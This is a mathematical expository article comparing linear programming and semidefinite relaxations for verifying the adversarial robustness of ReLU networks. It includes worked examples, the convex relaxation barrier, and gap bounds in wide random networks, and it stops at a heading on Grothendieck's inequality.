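# When semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks are tighter than linear programming relaxations

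## The verification problem and the two relaxations

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set, not just on a tested sample. The best-studied case is image classification. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give a different answer, and a verifier tries to prove that no change up to a given size can do this. An exact answer usually takes too long to compute, so many verifiers solve an easier convex problem, called a relaxation, which may fail to verify a correct network but never verifies an incorrect one. The two most important relaxations for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) are a linear program (LP), which handles each neuron separately, and a semidefinite program (SDP), which handles all the neurons together through one matrix. The SDP is much slower to solve. Whether it is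 worth the extra time depends on how much closer its bound is to the exact value, which varies widely between networks.

### The margin, and why it is hard to compute

A ReLU network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, y = w·x + b, which is the neuron's pre-activation, and outputs z = max(0, y). The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to follow by hand, with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

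z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₂), z₃ = max(0, −x₂).

The output z₁ + z₂ − z₃ always equals the larger of x₁ and x₂, because z₂ − z₃ equals x₂ and z₁ is the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₂, or zero if it doesn't.

Verification starts from an input x̄ that the network classifies correctly. The allowed inputs usually form a box, in which each coordinate may differ from x̄ by up to ε, or a ball, in which the Euclidean distance from x̄ is at most ε. For a given wrong class, the worst-case margin is the largest value of that class's score minus the right class's score over all allowed inputs. If it is negative for every wrong class, no allowed input changes the decision. With ten classes, this requires solving nine maximisation problems per image. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) instead minimises the size of the perturbation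 that makes a wrong class's score equal to the right class's.

The objective is linear in the last layer's values, and fixing the sign of every pre-activation makes the network linear too, so an ordinary LP finds the exact answer for each sign pattern. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, prove that for one hidden layer the worst of these answers is the true margin. But n neurons can have 2ⁿ sign patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, encountered this exponential growth in practice and proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden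 layer and a single output, for every input set that contains an open region.

Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. A neuron is stable if its pre-activation y keeps the same sign over all allowed inputs. Its output is then always 0 or always y, so it needs no case split. Only unstable neurons make verification difficult, and their number tends to grow with ε.

A relaxation avoids the case splits by maximising over a larger set. This set is convex, so a solver can find the optimum efficiently. It contains every true behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce, so the optimum is an upper bound on the margin. A negative bound proves that the network is robust, but a positive bound is inconclusive because it may come from a behaviour that the network cannot produce.

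In Bollig's network, let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and suppose that a wrong class leads the right one by max(x₁, x₂) − 1.9. The true margin is 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the network is robust. A relaxation proves this only if its upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) is below 1.9.

### The triangle LP

Take one unstable neuron, with known bounds l < 0 < u on its pre-activation y. The graph of z = max(0, y) over [l, u] consists of two line segments, flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rising to (u, u). The smallest convex set containing them is a triangle, which three linear inequalities describe:

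z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The third is the upper line, the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). For bounds of −1 and 1 it is z ≤ (y + 1)/2, which *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses as its illustration. The error is largest at y = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). That is ½ for bounds of ±1 and 1 for bounds of ±2, so looser bounds make a looser triangle. For a stable neuron, the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the relaxation is exact.

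The triangle LP puts one triangle around each unstable neuron, keeps the linear equations between layers unchanged, and maximises the margin. On Bollig's network, the pre-activation of z₁ lies in [−2, 2] and those of z₂ and z₃ lie in [−1, 1]. The upper lines give z₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 and z₂ ≤ (x₂ + 1)/2, while z₃ can be 0 whenever x₂ ≥ 0. With z₃ = 0, the output in the LP can reach x₁/2 + 3/2, which is 2 at x₁ = 1, whereas the true maximum is 1. The LP's bound on the margin is therefore 2 − 1.9 = +0.1, and the proof fails.

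Interval arithmetic is the way to get the bounds l and u that takes the least computation. Over a box, each first-layer pre-activation differs from its value at x̄ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and this range is exact. Over a ball, the Euclidean length of the weight vector replaces the sum. For later layers, interval arithmetic computes u by multiplying positive weights by the previous layer's upper bounds and negative weights by its lower bounds, and computes l the other way round. This ignores that neurons share inputs. If a second-layer neuron added z₂ and z₃ from the example, interval arithmetic would give the sum an upper bound of 2, though z₂ + z₃ equals |x₂| and never exceeds 1.

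A more careful verifier also solves LPs for the bounds, working forward through the layers and using two LPs per neuron to maximise and minimise its pre-activation. In the case just described, the two upper lines add up to (x₂ + 1)/2 + (1 − x₂)/2 = 1, so the LP recovers the true bound. Bound propagation, whose main example is the CROWN family of verifiers, is a compromise between the two approaches. It gives each ReLU one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound and substitutes them backwards, layer by layer, until only the input remains. Its bounds are generally looser than those of the full LP, but it scales to networks with millions of neurons, according to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

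### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of a single neuron's input and output, so no convex relaxation that considers only those two variables can be tighter. Some verifiers work with the constraints directly, while others solve a dual problem that penalizes violations of each of the network's equations, and in 2019 it was not obvious that they all had the same limit on tightness.

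In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) defined a framework that covers the LP-based verifiers then in use and gives each nonlinear layer its own convex enclosure. They proved that the best bound from the direct problem equals the best bound from the dual, even when one forms the dual from the original network equations, without the triangle relaxation. For ReLU networks, both bounds equal the optimum of the triangle LP. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

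To measure how low this ceiling is, they computed the tightest pre-activation bounds the LP allows for each neuron, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. They report the robust error, which is the share of test images on which some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. An exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gives lower and upper bounds on the true value, and the two LP methods give upper bounds. The rows below are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tested on the MNIST handwritten digits with perturbations limited to a box of radius ε.

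| Training | ε | True robust error (exact solver) | Bound from the optimal LP | Bound from a fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the LP bound itself | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the extra computation improved on the fast method by nine or ten percentage points but still left the bound far above the true value. The gap is small in the third row because the network was trained to suit the relaxation. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle unless a network was trained with an LP verifier in mind, in which case it is a mild one.

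*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for functions of several variables, the barrier cannot be avoided by rewriting the network as another that computes the same function. Even for the maximum of two numbers, the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that encodes it, as Mao and his co-authors note. The gap between 1 and 2 in Bollig's network is one instance of this. Another encoding might narrow such a gap, but none removes it in every case.

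Getting past the barrier requires constraints that use more information. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relates the neuron's output to its individual inputs, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. Other methods get tighter bounds by constraining groups of neurons jointly, but Mao and colleagues prove that even the best possible linear constraints on whole layers, taken one layer at a time, leave an error that can be arbitrarily large for some networks. The SDP is also outside the framework of Salman and colleagues, as they note, so their theorem does not limit how tight it can be.

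### The basic SDP

The SDP begins by writing the ReLU without a maximum. As Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, observed, z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The equation makes z equal to either 0 or y, and the inequalities then pick the larger. The bounds on an input coordinate turn into a quadratic in the same way. Here l and u bound the input x, where the triangle's l and u bounded a pre-activation. The statement l ≤ x ≤ u is the same as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or

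x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

Nothing has been relaxed so far. The problem has merely become one with linear and quadratic constraints, and it is as hard as before.

The next step replaces every product of two variables by a new variable. List the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden activations in one vector v = (1, x, z) and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are all the pairwise products. The top row holds 1, x and z themselves. Write P[x] for the entry that stands for x, P[xz] for the entry that stands for the product xz, and so on. Every constraint above is now linear in the entries of P. For one hidden layer with no constant terms, the problem is to maximise a weighted sum of the entries P[zⱼ] subject to:

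- P[zⱼ] ≥ 0 and P[zⱼ] ≥ wⱼ·P[x] for each neuron j,
- P[zⱼ²] = wⱼ·P[xzⱼ], which is the equation z(z − y) = 0,
- P[xᵢ²] ≤ (lᵢ + uᵢ)P[xᵢ] − lᵢuᵢ for each input i,
- the top left entry equals 1, and P really is of the form vvᵀ.

Only the last condition is now difficult. A matrix has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. Rank one means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A symmetric matrix P is positive semidefinite if aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. For example, the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, X), where X is a variable that stands in for x², is positive semidefinite exactly when X ≥ x². With rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), the matrix is positive semidefinite and has rank one, and it describes the real number 0.5 and its square. With rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.1), it is not positive semidefinite, since a = (−0.5, 1) gives −0.15. With rows (1, 0.5)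 and (0.5, 1), it is positive semidefinite but has rank two, and no number has value 0.5 and square 1.

The basic SDP keeps the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite and drops the requirement that it have rank one, because only the first defines a convex set. In the 2×2 example, this replaces the equation X = x² with the inequality X ≥ x². The input bound also limits X from above, so for an input in [−1, 1], X may lie anywhere between x² and 1. Some of the extra matrices this allows are averages of matrices that correspond to actual network behaviour. These don't loosen the bound, because the objective is linear and an average cannot do better than the best matrix in it. The looseness comes from the extra matrices that are not such averages.

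The formulation also handles other input sets that linear and quadratic constraints can describe. A ball, for example, needs a single inequality on the sum of the squares. For deeper networks, v lists the activations of every layer, and each layer gets its own copy of the constraints. The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ then apply to hidden activations too, and Raghunathan and colleagues computed them by interval arithmetic. When they left out the bounds at the intermediate layers, the SDP failed to certify more than 90% of test images. The formulation has changed little since, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts from the same constraints.

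The matrix P has one row for each input and each hidden neuron, plus one more. The largest networks in the 2018 experiments had 784 inputs and a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so P was a 1,285 × 1,285 matrix with about 826,000 distinct entries. Solving the SDP took around 25 minutes per image on average, compared with 5 minutes for the LP. Faster solvers have since appeared, but Chiu and colleagues still describe full SDPs as prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons.

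### What "tighter" means, and why it is not automatic

A relaxation is exact if its optimum equals the true optimum. The tighter of two relaxations is the one whose optimum is closer to the true one, which means a smaller upper bound on a margin or a larger lower bound in the minimal-perturbation problem. If the SDP's optimal P has rank one, the bound is exact and the top row of P gives the worst input. Zhang also requires this rank-one solution to be unique, because standard interior-point solvers converge to a solution of the highest available rank and would otherwise not return it.

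Writers often call the SDP the tighter relaxation without qualification, as Anderson and colleagues do. This fairly describes most measurements, but no general theorem establishes it for the basic SDP. The constraints above include the triangle's two lower sides, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y, but not its upper line. With one hidden layer, they use no pre-activation bounds. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* that the SDP can therefore be looser than the LP. Their example is a single neuron z = max(0, x) with input in [−4, 1]. At x = 0, the upper line caps z at 0.8. The basic SDP allows z = 1 there, because the matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 2), in the order 1, x, z, satisfies all its constraints.

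Bollig's network shows the opposite. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, the triangle around z₁ contains the point y = 0, z₁ = 1, where the LP reaches its false output of 2. In the SDP, the input bounds at that corner require both squares to be at most 1, and positive semidefiniteness requires them to be at least 1. Every entry of P must then take its true value, so z₁ is 0 and the output is 1. The SDP has some slack elsewhere in the box, and its optimum is ½ + 3√3/4, or about 1.80. This is well above the true maximum of 1 but below 1.9, so the SDP proves the example robust where the LP could not.

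Neither relaxation contains the other, and which one gives the better bound depends on the weights, the input set and the objective. Comparing them means finding when the SDP's optimum is below the LP's, how far below it can be, and when it equals the true margin.

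## How the matrix constraint ties neurons together

Both relaxations let a neuron's output rise above its true value. The triangle LP sets each neuron's upper limit using only that neuron's pre-activation and its bounds l and u. In the SDP, the limit also depends on products of inputs. All the neurons share these products, so values that raise one neuron's limit can lower another's.

### The matrix as a set of vectors

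A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the inner products of some set of vectors, one for each row. Raghunathan and colleagues use this fact to interpret P geometrically. Its vectors, called Gram vectors, are e for the constant 1, xᵢ for each input and zⱼ for each hidden neuron. The top left entry of P is 1, so e has length 1. The rest of the top row contains the numbers that the relaxation assigns to the inputs and activations. These equal e·xᵢ and e·zⱼ, the components of the vectors along e. The entry for the square of an input is the squared length ‖xᵢ‖². From here on, x, y and z are vectors, and e·x, e·y and e·z are the numbers they represent.

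For the earlier matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), which describes the real number 0.5, the vectors are e = (1, 0) and x = (0.5, 0), so x lies along e. For the one with rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which describes no real number, e is the same but x = (0.5, 0.87). This x still has position 0.5 along e, but its length is 1 and it makes an angle of 60° with e. In general, the entry for a square exceeds the true square by the squared length of the part of x perpendicular to e. In a rank-one solution, no vector has a perpendicular part, so Zhang can test exactness by checking whether all the vectors lie on one line.

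The input bounds limit how far a vector can stray from e. The constraint x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu becomes ‖x‖² ≤ (l + u)(e·x) − lu, and completing the square turns this into

‖x − ½(l + u)e‖ ≤ ½(u − l).

So x lies in a ball that meets the line through e at l and u. The part of x perpendicular to e has squared length at most (u − e·x)(e·x − l). This bound is zero when e·x equals l or u, as at the corner of Bollig's network, and largest, at ¼(u − l)², when e·x is halfway between them.

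Anderson and colleagues add up these limits to show that the squared lengths of the perpendicular parts of all the input vectors sum to at most ¼ of the sum of (uᵢ − lᵢ)². They use this bound to decide how to split an input box into smaller boxes on which the SDP is tighter. Cutting one input's range into p equal pieces divides that input's term by p².

### The ceiling for one neuron

A pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant, so it has a vector too: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b·e. The ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 becomes z·(z − y) = 0, which makes z perpendicular to z − y. Completing the square again gives

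‖z − y/2‖ = ‖y‖/2.

The vector z therefore lies on a sphere with centre y/2 and radius ‖y‖/2, which passes through both the origin and y. The two linear constraints, e·z ≥ 0 and e·z ≥ e·y, keep only the spherical cap whose points are at least as high, in the direction of e, as both the origin and y. Zhang writes the ReLU constraint as an inequality, z(z − y) ≤ 0, which fills in the inside of the cap without moving its top.

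To reach the top of the cap, start at the centre y/2 and go a distance of ‖y‖/2 in the direction of e. The largest output that the SDP allows for a given y is therefore

max e·z = (e·y + ‖y‖)/2.

The ReLU can be written in the same form, since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 for any number t. The SDP's ceiling is this formula with the absolute value |e·y| replaced by the length ‖y‖. A vector's length is at least the absolute value of its component along e, so the ceiling is never below the ReLU. It exceeds the ReLU by (‖y‖ − |e·y|)/2, which is the height of the cap.

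This error is zero when y lies along e, and it grows as y turns away. Suppose e·y = 1, so the correct output is 1. If y makes an angle of 60° with e, its length is 2 and the ceiling is 1.5. At 80°, the length is about 5.8 and the ceiling is about 3.4. A neuron that should be off can also get a positive output. For example, if e·y = −1 and ‖y‖ = 2, the ceiling is 0.5. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) points out that the SDP has no constraint on the angle itself and can only limit it indirectly, by limiting the length of y.

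The bottom of the cap causes no such error, because the smallest value of e·z is the correct output, max(0, e·y), attained at either z = 0 or z = y. When a neuron has a negative weight in the objective, maximising pushes its output down to this value. So for a given input, only neurons with positive weights make the bound too large.

In a deeper network, the vectors z of one layer are the inputs to the next, and long vectors loosen the next layer's upper limits. The bounds on intermediate activations matter because they keep these vectors short.

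### What the neurons share

With one hidden layer, once the input vectors are fixed, the SDP allows every neuron to be at the top of its cap at the same time. The neurons are coupled only through the input vectors, because every pre-activation vector is a weighted sum of them.

The LP has a similar structure, but its neurons share less. Once the values of the inputs are fixed, each output in the LP ranges over its own interval, whatever the other outputs are. In the SDP, fixing the values e·xᵢ still leaves the products P[xᵢxₖ] partly free. For a neuron with no constant term, these products determine the length of the pre-activation vector. With two inputs,

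‖y‖² = w₁²P[x₁²] + w₂²P[x₂²] + 2w₁w₂P[x₁x₂].

The solver can make y longer by changing P[x₁x₂], but the same entry appears in the formula for every other neuron that uses both inputs. If w₁w₂ is positive for one neuron and negative for another, a change that lengthens one neuron's vector shortens the other's.

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this coupling to the semidefinite constraint, which doesn't separate into one condition on P[z₁] and another on P[z₂]. The constraint covers every pair of neurons, so no one has to choose which ones to relate. It also makes the SDP computationally demanding. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that the running time of SDP methods grows roughly as the cube of the number of neurons.

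### A two-neuron example

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs, both in [−ε, ε], and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The objective is to maximise z₁ + z₂. The two neurons' weights have the same sign on x₁ and opposite signs on x₂. Both pre-activations range over [−2ε, 2ε].

At the fixed input x₁ = x₂ = ε/2, the pre-activations are ε and 0, and the true outputs are z₁ = ε and z₂ = 0. The LP's upper line is z ≤ (y + 2ε)/2 for both neurons, so the LP allows any z₁ from ε to 1.5ε with any z₂ from 0 to ε. These pairs form a rectangle, and z₁ + z₂ reaches 2.5ε at its top-right corner.

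In the SDP, the input bounds here reduce to ‖x₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖x₂‖ ≤ ε. Let both vectors have their full length ε. The one quantity still free is the product P[x₁x₂], whose true value is ε²/4. The SDP allows it to be anything from −ε²/2 to ε², with these results:

| P[x₁x₂] | Length of y₁ | Length of y₂ | Ceiling on z₁ | Ceiling on z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε² | 2ε | 0 | 1.5ε | 0 |
| 0 | 1.414ε | 1.414ε | 1.207ε | 0.707ε |
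| −ε²/2 | ε | 1.732ε | ε | 0.866ε |

In the first row, z₁ can be as large as in the LP, but z₂ must take its true value of 0. In the last row, z₂ can be largest, but z₁ must take its true value of ε. The middle row gives the largest sum, about 1.914ε. This is still well above the true sum of ε, but the LP's corner at (1.5ε, ε) is no longer feasible.

When the input varies over the whole box, the true maximum of the sum of the outputs is 2ε. If both pre-activations are positive, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is positive, the sum is that pre-activation, which is also at most 2ε.

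For the LP, adding the two upper lines gives

z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2ε)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2 = x₁ + 2ε.

The right-hand side reaches 3ε at x₁ = ε, for every allowed value of x₂, so the LP's bound is 3ε.

For the SDP, write y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the two pre-activation vectors. Adding the two ceilings gives

e·z₁ + e·z₂ ≤ ½(e·y₁ + ‖y₁‖) + ½(e·y₂ + ‖y₂‖) = e·x₁ + ½(‖y₁‖ + ‖y₂‖).

The two lengths can't both be 2ε. By the parallelogram law, which relates the sides of a parallelogram to its diagonals,

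‖x₁ + x₂‖² + ‖x₁ − x₂‖² = 2‖x₁‖² + 2‖x₂‖² ≤ 4ε².

When the squares of two lengths add up to at most 4ε², the lengths themselves add up to at most 2√2·ε, which requires them to be equal. Since e·x₁ is at most ε, the SDP's bound is at most

ε + √2·ε = (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.414ε.

The SDP attains this value. The first term is largest when x₁ = εe. The two pre-activation vectors then have equal lengths if x₂ is perpendicular to e, and x₂ can still have its full length ε. With these choices, both vectors have position ε along e and length √2·ε, so each output can reach (ε + √2·ε)/2, or about 1.207ε.

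All three maxima occur at the input x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, among others for the true network and the LP, so their outputs can be compared directly:

| | z₁ | z₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True network | ε | ε | 2ε |
| SDP | 1.207ε | 1.207ε | 2.414ε |
| Triangle LP | 1.5ε | 1.5ε | 3ε |

The LP's false solution gives each neuron an output of 1.5ε when its pre-activation is ε. The LP's upper lines allow this because each pre-activation can fall to −2ε somewhere in the box. At x₁ = ε, however, neither pre-activation can be negative, so each neuron's output equals its pre-activation. The LP includes x₁ as a variable, but its upper lines are the same for every value of x₁.

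The SDP partly uses it. With x₁ at its bound, the vector x₁ must lie along e, and only x₂ can have a perpendicular part. In the false solution, x₂ has value 0 but square ε². These values are legitimate on their own, because averaging the real inputs (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) also produces them. The network's true outputs at those inputs are (2ε, 0) and (0, 2ε), which average to (ε, ε), with a sum of 2ε. The error arises at the ReLUs, where the SDP requires z(z − y) to be zero only as a combination of matrix entries. This amounts to requiring it on average, which allows outputs of 1.207ε.

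The same calculation gives the SDP bound of about 1.80 for Bollig's network, which has objective z₁ + z₂ − z₃ and pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. At the SDP's optimum, both input vectors have length 1. The vector x₁ makes an angle of 30° with e, and x₂ is perpendicular to e, on the opposite side from x₁. The difference x₁ − x₂ then has length √3 and position √3/2 along e, so the ceiling on z₁ is 3√3/4. The ceiling on z₂ is ½. Since z₃ has a negative weight in the objective, it takes its smallest value, 0. The sum is ½ + 3√3/4.

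### Which neurons constrain each other

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) defines an input-sharing graph, which has a node for each unstable neuron and an edge between two neurons if some input has a nonzero weight in both. When the input region is a box, groups of neurons with no edges between them form separate problems that a verifier can solve one at a time. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) share no input, so the SDP's bound on their sum is the sum of its bounds on each. In a fully connected layer, nearly every neuron uses nearly every input.

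Whether two neurons that share inputs restrict each other also depends on the signs of their weights. In a single hidden layer with no constant terms and a box [−ε, ε] for each input, a pre-activation vector's length is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. It reaches this length when all the terms wᵢxᵢ have full length and point in the same direction. Two neurons can both reach their maximum lengths only if their weights agree in sign on every shared input or disagree on every one. The neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) can do so, and neither restricts the other's length. The neurons in the worked example can't, because their weights agree in sign on x₁ and disagree on x₂. In a wide layer with random weights, almost every pair has mixed signs like these, and the gap between the two relaxations grows with the size of the network.

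For these centred boxes, the greatest possible length of y equals the neuron's upper bound u, and the lower bound l is −u. The LP's upper line is therefore (e·y + u)/2, while the SDP's ceiling is (e·y + ‖y‖)/2. Since ‖y‖ ≤ u, the SDP's ceiling is never above the LP's. The lowest outputs they allow are the same, so in this setting the SDP's bound is at least as tight as the LP's. The argument fails when the box is not centred at zero or the neurons have constant terms, because y can then be longer than u. For example, the neuron with input in [−4, 1] had an upper bound of 1, but its vector could have length 2.

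Linear relaxations can also capture links between neurons if they treat several neurons together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains one such method, k-ReLU, which considers every combination of on and off states for a group of k neurons and forms the smallest convex set that contains them all. In the two-neuron example, this would give the exact answer of 2ε, provided that the method is also given which pairs of pre-activations can occur together. But k neurons have 2ᵏ combinations, so the method is practical only for small groups. The SDP relates all the neurons in a layer at once, but less precisely, and gives 2.414ε in the same example.

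## How large the gap can be in wide random networks

In the two-neuron example, the LP's bound exceeded the SDP's by about a quarter. In wider networks the ratio between the two bounds can be as large as one likes. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with random weights. It has d inputs, each in [−1, 1], and one hidden layer of m neurons with no constant terms. Each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the objective is the sum of the m outputs. Their Proposition 1 gives

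LP bound ≥ md/2, always,

SDP bound ≤ γ(m√d + d√m), with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)),

where γ is a constant that does not depend on m or d. If m and d both equal n, the LP's bound grows like n² and the SDP's at most like n√n, so their ratio grows at least as fast as √n.

### Why the LP bound is at least md/2

We can show that a maximum is at least some value by finding one allowed point that reaches it. At the input x = 0, every pre-activation is 0 and the true network outputs 0.

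A neuron's pre-activation y is a sum of d terms, each between −1 and 1, so its bounds over the whole box are l = −d and u = d. The upper line of its triangle relaxation is z ≤ (y + d)/2, which allows an output of d/2 at y = 0. Once the input is fixed, the LP lets all m neurons reach their upper lines at the same time. If every y is 0, their outputs can therefore sum to md/2 in the LP, while the true sum is 0.

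The bound in this half of the proof holds for any weights of ±1, random or not, because u = d whatever the signs are. Each neuron reaches a pre-activation of d at the corner of the box whose signs match its weights. At that corner, another random neuron's pre-activation is a sum of d random signs, which is typically about √d in size. With 1,000 inputs, that is about 32 instead of 1,000. The LP's upper lines use d for every neuron, although no single input brings more than a few pre-activations near d.

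### Why the SDP bound is smaller

The upper bound on the SDP comes from a lemma that holds for any weights, random or not:

SDP bound ≤ √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖.

Here c is the list of output weights and ‖c‖ is its Euclidean length. W is the matrix with one row of input weights per neuron, and ‖W‖ is its operator norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The proof below works with the Gram vectors and requires only the ReLU equation and the input bounds.

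1. Let T be the sum of the squared lengths ‖zⱼ‖² over all neurons. The number e·zⱼ is at most ‖zⱼ‖ in absolute value, since e has length 1. The objective is the sum of the terms cⱼ(e·zⱼ), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖c‖√T.

2. The ReLU equation says that ‖zⱼ‖² = zⱼ·yⱼ, and yⱼ is the weighted sum of the input vectors. Adding over the neurons gives T = Σ Wⱼᵢ(zⱼ·xᵢ), where the sum runs over all neurons j and inputs i.

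3. For ordinary numbers aⱼ and bᵢ, the definition of the operator norm gives Σ Wⱼᵢaⱼbᵢ ≤ ‖W‖‖a‖‖b‖. Apply this to each coordinate of the Gram vectors in turn and add up the results. With Cauchy–Schwarz once more, T is at most ‖W‖ · √T · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²).

4. The input bounds limit each ‖xᵢ‖² to 1, so the sum of these squares is at most d. Hence T ≤ ‖W‖√T√d, and dividing by √T gives √T ≤ ‖W‖√d. Putting this into step 1 proves the lemma.

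In Proposition 1 all the output weights are 1, so ‖c‖ = √m. A standard theorem on random matrices says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d + √log(1/δ). Choosing δ = exp(−(m + d)) makes the last term √(m + d), which is at most √m + √d. The product √d · ‖W‖ · √m is then at most a constant times m√d + d√m, as claimed.

For large matrices of random signs, ‖W‖ is close to √m + √d. When m = d = 1000, this is 2√1000, or about 63, so by the lemma the SDP's bound is at most about 63,000. The LP's bound is at least 500,000.

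The lemma's bound is loose even here. The SDP's optimum is the sum of the neurons' ceilings, ½(e·yⱼ + ‖yⱼ‖). The argument above limits the sum of the lengths ‖yⱼ‖ to 63,000, but the sum of the positions e·yⱼ can only reach about 25,000, because the random weights on each input mostly cancel when added over the neurons. The SDP's optimum is therefore at most half the sum of these two limits, or about 44,000.

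How much the SDP improves on the LP depends on ‖W‖. If every weight is +1, all the neurons compute the same function, ‖W‖ is √(md), and the lemma gives md. This is the true maximum, reached when every input is 1, and the LP gives the same value, so there is no gap. At the opposite extreme, an n × n matrix of ±1 entries whose rows are all perpendicular to each other has norm √n, half the random value. The two-neuron example is the smallest case of this. Proposition 1 is therefore about neurons whose weight vectors point in very different directions, and a trained network's weights may or may not be like that.

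Every neuron in this network is also unstable, however small the box, because every pre-activation is zero at the centre. Shrinking the box from [−1, 1] to [−ε, ε] multiplies both bounds by ε and leaves their ratio unchanged. In an ordinary network, shrinking the box makes more neurons stable, which tightens the LP relaxation.

### The true maximum grows at the SDP's rate

The SDP bound could be smaller than the LP bound and still be far too large. Inputs that produce a large output show that it isn't, because the true maximum must be at least that large. Two simple choices of input are enough.

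One way to get a lower bound on the maximum of the summed outputs is to pick the signs of the inputs at random. Each pre-activation is then a sum of d random signs, whose absolute value averages about √(2d/π), or 0.8√d. The pre-activation is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average after the ReLU is half of this, and the m outputs add up to about 0.4m√d on average. The maximum is at least as large as this average.

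The other choice sets each input to the sign of the sum of its m weights. The pre-activations then add up to the absolute values of these d sums, added together, or about 0.8d√m. Each output is at least as large as its pre-activation, so the outputs add up to at least this much.

The larger of the two values is always at least about a quarter of m√d + d√m. The SDP's bound and the true maximum therefore grow at the same rate, and the LP's bound has the wrong order of growth. These are the figures when m = d = n:

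| n | LP bound, at least | SDP bound, at most | True maximum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 63,000 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |

The comparison proves nothing for very small networks. The LP's guaranteed minimum exceeds the lemma's bound only when n is above 16.

The same estimate appears in a puzzle that Elwyn Berlekamp built at Bell Labs in the 1960s, an array of lights with a switch for each row and column that reverses every light in that line. The player tries to maximize the score, which is the number of lights on minus the number off. *Geometric Variants of the Gale–Berlekamp Switching Game* (Dumitrescu, 2024) reproduces the classical proof that the player can reach a score of about 0.8n√n on any n × n array. If the array represents the weight matrix, with +1 for a light that is on and −1 for one that is off,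 the best score equals the largest possible sum of the absolute pre-activations. The network's outputs at the input x that achieves this sum and at −x add up to the best score, so the true maximum is at least half of it. The true maximum therefore grows at least as fast as n√n for any choice of ±1 weights. For rectangular arrays, *Upper bounds for the constants of Bennett's inequality* (Pellegrino and Raposo, 2021) shows that some m × d arrays never allow a score above about 1.26 times the larger of m√d and d√m, so the growth rate found above is also the best possible guarantee.

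### Grothendieck's inequality

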